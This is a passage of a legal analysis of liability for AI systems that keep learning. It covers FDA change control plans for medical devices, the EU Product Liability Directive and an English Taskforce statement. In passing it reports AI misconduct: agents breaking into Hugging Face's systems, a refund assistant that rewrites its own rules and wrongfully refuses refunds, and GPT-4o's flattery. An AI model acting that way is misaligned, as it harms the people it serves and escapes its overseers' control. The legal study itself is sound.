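The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The earlier version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the company can test. For example, a company might retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, or let it accept images from other makes of scanner. It can't use the plan to change what the device is for. The description must also specify how often changes will happen, whether every copy of the device will change the same way or each hospital will get its own version, and whether a person or the software will put them into effect.

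The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company has to keep the test cases separate from the training data, because a model tested on cases it was trained on would score too well. It also sets the pass mark before testing. Under the guidance, the company should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. Without the comparison with the original, a device could lose two percentage points of accuracy in each of five updates and end up ten points worse, even though each update looked acceptable. If a new version fails and the company can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it has to record the failure and keep the new version off the market.

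The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together. Suppose a company plans to have a device flag more scans as suspicious and also read images from cheaper scanners. Each change might be harmless by itself, but together they could produce so many false alarms that doctors start ignoring the device.

The guidance isn't binding, but if a company departs from an approved plan, its device would generally become legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The FDA could then seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

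### A feeding-tube reader

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the device finds 85% of misplaced tubes. The plan would let the company raise this to 90% by retraining the model, and do so separately for each hospital using that hospital's own scans.

A hospital supplies 4,000 new scans on which its radiologists have marked the tube's position. The company retrains the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. The new version finds 91% of misplaced tubes and raises no more false alarms than the plan allows. The company can install it at that hospital, update the instructions for use and record what it did, all without a new application.

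Suppose the company then finds that it can use the same scans to train the model to detect a collapsed lung just as accurately. In the FDA's example, the company has to apply again to add this feature, because the plan mentioned only feeding tubes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in a law firm's summary of the current guidance that a plan covers only the changes it specifies.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the company doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so it also needs a new application. The feeding-tube company would need one if its plan required two radiologists to agree on the position of each tube and it relied on only one.

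An update to Fibresolve shows how modest these changes can be. The software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. Under its plan, the manufacturer added a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and gave 26 false alarms, down from 29. Differences this small could be due to chance. The manufacturer had committed only to ruling out a drop of ten percentage points, so even a slightly worse version might have passed.

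### Changes the device makes by itself

In these examples, people at the company decide whether to release each new version. The FDA's guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which the software makes changes automatically. The agency says it will consider plans for such devices, suggests that companies limit how far the automatic updates can go, and advises them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

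Medical devices that change by themselves have remained mostly theoretical. When the FDA published the guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they could not change by themselves. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, describes marketed devices as still generally locked. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an approved plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

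Other regulators are no more permissive. China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. EU device law has no explicit procedure for approving self-learning algorithms, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests that this may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

So far, the plans have mainly led to a series of fixed models rather than devices that modify their own behaviour, and an expert can still examine each model after an accident.

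### How many devices have a plan

Most manufacturers don't use the plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

Other researchers have counted more plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025 alone. Those two figures add up to more than 43, so the researchers can't all have counted the same things. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. The radiology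 study found that the agency's database didn't match its device summaries for 9 of the 34 devices examined. The plans are clearly still uncommon, but the exact share of devices with one is uncertain.

### The EU's rule on changes fixed in advance

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. (The term "substantial modification" has different consequences in EU liability law.)

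*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider has to give. A provider might therefore write only that its model "will adapt to local data". A court could learn very little from that about which changes the provider had considered. The FDA's requirement to link each change to a particular test is more useful to a court.

The exception will not matter for some time, because an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Manufacturers must also comply with the EU's separate law on medical devices, under which an update may still require a new assessment. The European Commission proposed adding change control plans to that law in December 2025. Freyer, Cobbaert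 and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, but note that it would help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate.

### What a plan does for responsibility

Boonen could explain his price of 10 bitcoin, but the maker of the feeding-tube reader can't explain why a retrained model missed a particular tube. The maker still can't claim that it didn't expect the retraining, because it proposed the change, set the pass mark and described the risks to the FDA. Matthias argued that manufacturers lose control of machines that learn in use, but this manufacturer set written limits on how far its machine may change.

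Suppose the retrained reader misses a misplaced feeding tube and liquid food enters a patient's lung. Investigators can start by comparing the update with the plan. If the company skipped a test or added a feature that the plan didn't mention, it broke its commitment, and the patient has good evidence of carelessness. If the hospital's radiologists marked tubes wrongly on the training scans, the hospital may share the blame, but the company would probably still be partly responsible because the protocol should have included a way to check the scans.

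A company that followed its plan perfectly is harder to judge. Even a good update can misclassify some patients whom the old version classified correctly. The two versions of Fibresolve gave different results for ten of the 300 patients, and the published figures imply that the new version was right about eight and the old one about two. The manufacturer could not have known when it wrote its plan which two patients those would be. But it chose to accept that kind of trade-off, so it is reasonable to ask it to answer for the result even if it doesn't deserve blame.

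The FDA's approval could also help the manufacturer in court, as evidence that an expert regulator had found the risk acceptable. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest form of review. That protection is much weaker for devices reviewed through the lighter 510(k) route, which nearly all AI radiology devices have used.

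An injured patient also has to see a plan before she can use it as evidence. Eglovitch reports that in 72% of cases the public information covered all four elements that Dabek and colleagues looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for notifying users. The radiology study found that public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or specify what decline in performance would trigger retraining. A patient might need a court order to find out whether the company had ignored its own warning signs.

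### Whether a plan could work for a general-purpose agent

A feeding-tube reader does one job, so it is fairly easy to list and test the ways it might change. The shop's refund assistant does a wider range of things, but a plan could probably still work. It might allow the agent to edit its instructions on tone and common questions, but not on who gets a refund. After every edit, ordinary software could run the assistant on 300 invented requests, including one for a kettle that stopped heating on day 20, and restore the old file if wrongful refusals increased. The agent's line about dishonest customers would be outside the plan and would probably also fail the test.

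Approving changes to OpenClaw in advance would be much more difficult. People ask it to do almost anything, so no one could write a short list of all the useful changes or a set of tests that represented its work. Freyer and colleagues see the same difficulty in medicine, where an agent may consult a research database that keeps growing. Tests also miss problems they don't measure, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

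The company that sells an agent may not control the model the agent runs on. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's summary of a discussion paper on generative AI devices, notes that the FDA expects some manufacturers to rely on other companies' models. A plan could require new tests whenever the underlying model changes, but the manufacturer would have to know about the change first.

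A plan for a general-purpose agent could instead list what must not change. For example, the agent might be free to edit anything except a rule that its owner must approve public posts and payments. Ordinary software would enforce that rule. This might have prevented Rathbun's attack. It would also establish the limits as the developer's stated choice more firmly than a model specification does, which describes how a developer intends its model to behave. But responsibility for harm within those limits would be much less clear. An injured person could argue that the developer had accepted every change it didn't forbid, and the developer could reply that it had never considered the one that caused the harm.

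According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA is considering another approach for generative AI devices, which might test a device's competence in a way loosely based on how doctors qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA seems willing to balance checks before release against checks afterwards. A competence test seems more realistic for an agent than a list of changes, since no one asks a newly qualified doctor to list everything she will learn. But an agent can't lose a licence or be sued for harm, as a doctor who picks up a dangerous habit can, so a regulator that stopped asking for a list would still have to decide which company is responsible for whatever the agent learns.

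## Products that keep learning: the EU Product Liability Directive

If a product learns something dangerous after it goes on sale and injures someone, EU law will soon make the manufacturer pay in most cases, even if the company was not careless. The rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a directive from 1985, when few products changed after they left the factory.

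The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording, which started the rules a day later. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both for years.

### Which countries have passed it

A directive binds governments rather than companies, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law, also by 9 December. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in summer 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's August survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found drafts in twelve other countries and no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

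Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria is late, as its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a person injured there generally can't enforce the directive against a company. She would have to rely on the old national law, which judges should read in line with the new rules as far as the old law's wording allows. She might also have a claim against the government for the delay.

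### Software as a product, and the harms that count

In the Garcia case, a Florida judge had to decide whether a chatbot app was a product. The Directive settles this for the EU by defining software, including AI systems, as a product. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or the developer's servers, and whether or not the customer paid for it. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's software under its own brand.

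The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. This may protect the makers of OpenClaw, but a company that built OpenClaw into a commercial product would be liable for defects in it.

Information is not a product either, so an author isn't liable under these rules for a mistake in an e-book. It is less clear how the rules apply to chatbots. In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, the Spanish law professor Guillem Izquierdo Grau (2026) imagines a user with a fever who asks a chatbot for medical advice. He concludes that the manufacturer of the user's phone would not be liable, which seems right, but he also thinks AI systems generally have to be part of a device to fall under the rules. Recital 13 of the Directive, one of the numbered explanations before its articles, suggests otherwise because it covers software sold on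 its own. The chatbot's developer has therefore made a product. A court would still have to decide whether bad advice is a defect in that product or only information, much as the Florida judge separated the app from the ideas it conveyed.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The old minimum of 500 euros for property damage has been removed. Property claims don't cover the defective product itself or anything its owner uses only for work. The rule is stricter for data, where any professional use rules out compensation. A photographer, for example, could not claim for the loss of pictures taken for clients.

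Most of the disputes described so far would fall outside these limits. The shop's customer could claim if she burned herself because the assistant told her the faulty kettle was safe, but not for the refund it refused. Heyneman's 24,000 francs would not be covered, because the loss would be purely financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Shambaugh could not claim for damage to his reputation.

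### When learning makes a product defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect, or than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test. A court has to consider all the circumstances, and Article 7(2)(c) includes among them the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale, which the 1985 directive did not mention.

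According to Recital 32, the reason is that people can reasonably expect a manufacturer to design its software so that the product doesn't start behaving dangerously. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The reply to Matthias about the decision to release a learning machine rests on much the same reasoning.

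Article 7 makes learning only one factor among several in deciding whether a product is defective. Read literally, the recital would go further and make manufacturers liable for nearly everything a learning product does, but recitals only help judges to interpret the articles. A robot mower that has learned a sensible route and bumps into someone who steps backwards onto it may be as safe as anyone could expect, but one that has learned to leave the garden is not. Under Recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the manufacturer would still be liable even if the manual said that "routes may vary".

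### Manufacturer's control and two defences

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This later-defect defence made sense for a product like a kettle, which the manufacturer has no further contact with after selling it. But it would defeat almost every claim over harmful behaviour that a machine learned in its third year of use.

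The new rules keep the defence in Article 11(1)(c) but remove most of it for software. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that is within the manufacturer's control. According to Recital 50, this includes defects that arise through "machine-learning algorithms".

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it adds a component to the product or modifies it, or allows someone else to do either. It also has control if it can send updates, even if it never does. Makers of connected products will often keep that ability for years.

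To use the development-risk defence, the manufacturer has to prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. Its own ignorance is irrelevant. The restriction in Article 11(2) on software within the manufacturer's control applies only to the later-defect defence. Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, misreads it as applying to the development-risk defence too.

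The defence could therefore become important for AI, because manufacturers can plausibly say that no one knew what a system would learn. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what counts as the defect. Engineers could easily have discovered in 2027 that a robot was able to leave the garden, even if no one could have discovered which path it would take in 2030. Recital 52 also requires the manufacturer to consider the state of knowledge for as long as it controls the product, so if research reveals the problem in 2029, a manufacturer still in control can't rely on what people knew in 2027.

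Countries may abolish this defence in some circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland has never had the defence and its draft law still leaves it out, while Croatia, Germany, Hungary and six others are keeping it. A robot's maker could therefore be liable in Finland for a defect that it would not be liable for in Germany.

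### A garden robot on a timeline

Suppose a family in Germany buys a robot mower that learns from experience which routes use the least battery. The events below lead to an injury on the pavement outside.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | The maker puts the robot on the market |
| May 2029 | The maker sends an update, *or* the owner blocks the robot's internet access, *or* another firm retrains it |
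| April 2030 | The robot learns to reach the front lawn through a gap in the hedge and along the pavement |
| June 2030 | It knocks over a passer-by, who breaks her wrist |

**The maker still sends updates.** The robot is within the maker's control. The maker can prove that the route did not exist in March 2027, but this doesn't help, because the defect comes from software it controls. Arguing that nobody could have discovered the problem would probably fail too, since an engineer could have found it by running the robot in a simulated garden with a gap in the hedge. The passer-by should get her medical costs and lost earnings.

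**The owner has disconnected the robot.** It has kept learning from its own sensors but can't receive updates. Article 4(5) refers to the manufacturer's ability to supply updates, and this manufacturer can offer them but can't install them. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if the owner never installed it, which suggests that this manufacturer lost control of the robot in May 2029. A court might disagree if the owner could reconnect the robot by pressing a button.

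If the maker has lost control, it can use the later-defect defence, and the result depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the route along the pavement, it arose in April 2030 and the maker is not liable. If the defect is software that allowed the robot to learn its way out of the garden, it was there from the start and the defence fails. The second description fits Recital 32 better, so the passer-by should probably still win. She would probably lose if the owner had removed a built-in boundary that the robot could not unlearn.

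If the maker is liable, it must compensate the passer-by in full, even if the owner had blocked an update that would have kept the robot in the garden. Under Article 13, someone else's mistake doesn't reduce her claim. She could also sue the owner for negligence under German law. If the robot had injured the owner instead, the court could have reduced the owner's compensation, perhaps to nothing.

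**Another firm has retrained it.** A garden-equipment dealer buys the robot second-hand, retrains its navigation to clear leaves from paths as well, and sells it to the family. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, so the dealer is liable for the modified robot. The dealer could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed, such as a loose blade, but this defence does not cover the navigation it retrained.

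The original maker can argue that the defect arose later, from someone else's software. This defence should succeed unless the maker authorised the retraining, for example through an official dealer programme. Merely making retraining possible would probably not count as authorisation, judging by Recital 18, which applies that principle to added components. If the robot could already have learned to go onto the pavement before the retraining, the passer-by could claim all her losses from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

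If a dealer retrained the robot for the family and returned it, the dealer might not count as the robot's manufacturer, because it never supplied the robot to anyone. The passer-by could try to argue that the new navigation software was a separate product that the dealer had made. If the owner had retrained the robot as a hobby, he would not be a manufacturer, and the passer-by would have to prove that he was careless.

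### How the passer-by could prove it

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The passer-by knows only that a mower hit her on the pavement. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the maker to present that evidence in a form people can understand, so the maker could not simply hand over a file of several million weights.

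Article 10 then lets the court presume that the robot was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A mower driving along a public pavement seems nearly as clear, though the maker could argue that the software was working properly and had found an efficient route.

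A further presumption applies when proof would be excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons. The passer-by would then have to show only that a defect was likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning may cause such difficulty, and she need not explain how the AI works or how its features make her case hard to prove. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help most when the maker holds the evidence. In the version where the owner cut the robot off, the maker has the original design and test results, but the learned map is stored in the robot, in the owner's shed. The Directive lets national law decide whether a court can demand evidence from someone who isn't a party to the case. A presumption might make up for the missing evidence, unless the maker could use its own tests to show that the robot as sold would not have left the garden.

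The rules will also vary somewhat between countries. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's does not. Finland and Sweden may, however, make it easier to show excessive difficulty. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this.

### Ten years, and whether learning restarts the clock

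The passer-by has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. The absolute limit is ten years from when the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The ten-year limit for claims against the maker therefore expires in March 2037. If the robot first hits someone in June 2038, that person can't claim under these rules, even if the maker sent an update the week before.

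A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. In the version with the dealer, claims over the retrained robot would remain possible until 2039.

Recital 40 extends this to modifications "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", but the product becomes new only if the change is substantial. Product safety law may supply the test for that. Where it doesn't, Article 4(18) requires the change to alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

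The route along the pavement clearly creates a new hazard, but it may not change the robot's performance or purpose, since the robot is still mowing the same lawn. Even if it does, the maker could point to its risk assessment. If the assessment said that the robot might learn to leave the garden, the change was foreseen and the liability period doesn't restart, so a maker that never considered the problem could be liable for longer than one that did.

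A careful maker that writes down a danger gains less than it might seem, because it could hardly claim that no one was able to discover the danger, and a court would want to know why it had not prevented it. The same would apply to a European manufacturer that listed its planned changes in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices.

The start of the new period can also be hard to identify. Under Recital 40, it runs from when the modification is "actually made". That date is clear when a dealer retrains a robot, but a robot that adjusts its routes a little every night may become dangerous over several months, and lawyers would have to argue about which night's change started the period.

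Izquierdo Grau thinks the fixed limit suits learning products badly and proposes starting the ten years when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. This would help someone injured in 2038 by a robot that was still receiving updates. But Article 17 plainly starts the period when the product goes on the market, and a court could not easily read it differently. The European Law Institute had earlier proposed an exception for damage caused by machine learning, but legislators did not adopt it. Izquierdo Grau's proposal would also give manufacturers a reason to end support early, because the ten years would not start until they did. He concedes that products become obsolete so quickly that ten years may often be enough.

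### Continuous learning is not the same as generative AI

Izquierdo Grau also argues that Article 7(2)(c) should apply to generative AI, by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. In his view, other AI can't change after sale and is closer to ordinary programmed software.

Being generative and continuing to learn are separate properties. Generative AI normally means a system that produces text, images or other content. Most language models in use do this with weights that stay fixed between updates. The garden robot produces only steering commands, but it learns every day, as did the lift that Matthias described in 2004.

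If Izquierdo Grau only means "systems that keep learning", his argument works but the label is a poor choice. A court that took the label literally would wrongly ignore the robot's learning because the robot isn't generative, although the article refers to "any ability" to learn. It would also wrongly look for later learning in a chatbot whose weights had not changed since release.

A person injured by a fixed model doesn't need the provision on learning. Any dangerous tendency in the weights was there when the developer released them, so the developer can't argue that it arose later. Her difficulty is showing that the tendency amounts to a defect.

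Some agents fall between these cases. The shop's refund assistant has fixed weights but edits its own instruction file. A court that checked only the weights would conclude that the assistant had learned nothing. The words "acquire new features" probably cover the edited file, and the reasoning in Recital 32 certainly does, because the developer designed the assistant to change.

Izquierdo Grau is more convincing about why the manufacturer should be liable. He describes three ways learning can go wrong: the system uses outdated data, ignores relevant information, or performs a new function badly. The robot might follow a map from before a fence went up, ignore a sensor that detects paving, or attempt a shortcut it can't make safely. He argues that the manufacturer can correct the problem in each case. This is true of the robot that still receives updates, but if the owner has cut the robot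 off from them, the manufacturer could only have designed it better beforehand.

### Industry's objections

German industry has opposed much of this. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, the country's main industry federation, the BDI, welcomes Germany's decision not to go beyond the EU rules in its bill but objects to extending those rules to software. A written statement to a Bundestag committee contrasts liability for software and AI with the government's promise to make Germany a leading location for digital technology.

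The Directive's answer is that clear rules will encourage people to adopt new technology, and that injured people deserve the same protection whatever technology hurt them. The minutes of the Bundestag committee likewise describe the reform as adapting the law to digital products while protecting consumers. Neither side gives figures on how much innovation would suffer or benefit. The argument for equal treatment is stronger, because a broken wrist is the same injury whether a loose wheel or a route the machine learned caused it.

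The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an opinion from the chamber that represents Germany's states, draws attention to the bill's costs for manufacturers, especially component makers. A small company that supplies the robot's navigation software, for example, could have to compensate the passer-by in full. It has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions. The Directive also lets a small software company and the robot maker agree that the robot maker won't pass the cost on to the software company. But neither that agreement nor any other contract can take away the passer-by's claim.

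Very small developers are exposed to the same liability but have less money to cover it. Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding tool and is about to test a first app with other users, compares the new legal position to a kettle manufacturer's. Januschewsky argues that these rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that build software.

Since the ability to send updates keeps a product within the manufacturer's control, a manufacturer can reduce its liability by giving up that ability, which could hurt customers. The Directive does not require anyone to provide updates. A manufacturer that stopped updating its robots after two years could argue that anything they learned later was outside its control. Under Recital 32, it would still be liable for having designed a robot that could learn dangerous behaviour, and other laws may require updates. Even so, it would face less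 liability for abandoning its customers than one might want.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves uncovered

People whose losses fall outside these rules have to rely on other national law, which often requires them to prove that someone was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. The proposal covered deployers as well as developers. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

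Deployers are the most obvious gap. A business that uses an AI system badly does not count as its manufacturer unless it has put its own name on the system, or has substantially modified it and put it back on the market. If a company lets an agent edit its own instructions, never reads them, and the agent injures someone, the victim may have a claim against the developer for a defective product. But to hold the company liable, she has to prove negligence without the help the proposal would have given her.

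Only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive, so businesses that suffer harm cannot. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A European company in the same position could not use the Directive to claim compensation. If the agents had destroyed a person's files during internal testing, that person's claim might also fail, since a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service.

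That incident has revived the argument over the withdrawn law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, named Axel Voss among the members of Parliament who see gaps in the present law.

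The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act may well prevent some accidents, and the Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models who break it. But a fine doesn't compensate a company whose systems an agent has broken into. That company still has to find a national law that covers its loss and prove who was at fault.

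## Ordinary English law or legal personality for AI

The customer with the faulty kettle bought it from a British shop, so the EU's new rules would not help her. Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old directive and generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. If the refund assistant told her the kettle was safe and it then burned her, she could sue the kettle's manufacturer under the Act, but not the assistant's developer. She would have to bring any claim over the advice in contract or negligence.

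The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that existing private law can deal with most harm from AI. The Law Commission of England and Wales was less confident in its 2025 discussion paper. It warned of "liability gaps", in which no one is liable for what an AI system does, and raised the possibility of making AI systems legal persons.

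The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. They have few AI cases to consult instead.

### Autonomy as the definition of AI

The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the definition depends on autonomy, not on machine learning or any other technique. An autonomous system's output is hard to predict from its input, its reasoning is hard to see, and its user has limited control over the result. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026), a blog post on the January draft, takes the definition to mean systems whose outputs no one programmed. On that reading, the trained model and the agent that edits its own instructions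 are AI, but the shop's decision table is not.

The definition does not separate learned from self-modified conduct. The Law Commission comes a little closer to this by treating autonomy (working with little human control) and adaptiveness (changing over time) as two features that can each make a system harder to predict.

### Who owes a duty of care

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. For example, the shop's contract with its supplier might specify who pays if the assistant gives dangerous advice. If no contract covers the harm, the injured person usually has to prove negligence.

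One of the Taskforce's examples is a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the software's maker may also owe the patient a duty of care if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot.

A company that issues updates to deal with risks is more likely to owe a duty, because it has taken on some responsibility for those risks. This could discourage updates, as the EU's rule on manufacturer's control might. But A&O Shearman, a law firm, thinks companies will usually worry more about being sued for not fixing a known fault.

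The developer of a general-purpose model has a less direct connection to the patient. Its model could be used in a scan reader, a refund assistant or a video game, so a claimant may find it hard to show that the developer should have foreseen the use that harmed her. English courts are also reluctant to impose a duty towards an indeterminate class of people. The Taskforce therefore thinks these developers are unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

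This does not exempt the developer. Answering customers' questions is one of the most obvious uses of a language model, and bad safety advice is an obvious way for it to go wrong, so a developer sued over the kettle could not easily claim that it failed to foresee the use or the harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's summary of the statement, notes that a model developer may owe a duty where a foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm, and connects this with the facts of the Raine lawsuit.

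More of the liability will probably fall on companies that build applications on other companies' models. A&O Shearman calls them the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their customers without being able to pass the cost back to the model's developer. This makes some sense, since a company selling refund assistants can test the model on refunds, while the developer can't test it for every possible business. But if the fault is in the model's weights, the company in the middle may be unable to fix it.

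The Taskforce suggests deciding whether a company was careless with machine-learning software by examining the data that went into it and the tests of its outputs, and cites the Singapore appeal over B2C2's trading program. The claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

### Knives, children and broken chains

The carelessness must also have caused the harm. If a developer releases an agent with too few safeguards and the agent is later involved in an injury, the developer may argue that someone or something else broke the chain of causation.

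That argument will often succeed if a criminal misused the agent. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that a customer might stab someone but generally isn't liable if it happens, because the attacker made an independent decision. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the developer could still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a powerful model could do much more damage than a knife if misused. A developer running a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which a knife manufacturer can't do after the sale.

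The Taskforce compares an agent that acted by itself to a child. A child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, even if the child acts deliberately. An adult who carelessly leaves fireworks within a six-year-old's reach can't avoid liability just by pointing out that the child chose to light one. The Taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the factors that would matter, including the AI's capabilities and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

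The comparison with parents works well for the refund assistant that edits its own instruction file, since the shop let it write rules and could expect some bad ones. It works less well for more independent systems. Parents don't have to watch a teenager as closely as a toddler, and an adult child is responsible for their own acts. An AI system can't take over responsibility because it isn't a legal person.

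Pinsent Masons take the statement to mean that the more autonomous a system is, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That may be true only up to a point. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless the law of negligence and other civil wrongs develops further.

### Proving what would have happened otherwise

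A claimant normally has to show that she would have escaped harm "but for" the defendant's carelessness. With an opaque system, nobody may know what it would have done if the developer had taken more care. The Taskforce suggests several ways to address this. Experts could run the system again with different inputs or safeguards and see whether the harmful output still appears. If the defendant failed to keep records that it should have kept, the court could judge the claimant's evidence more generously.

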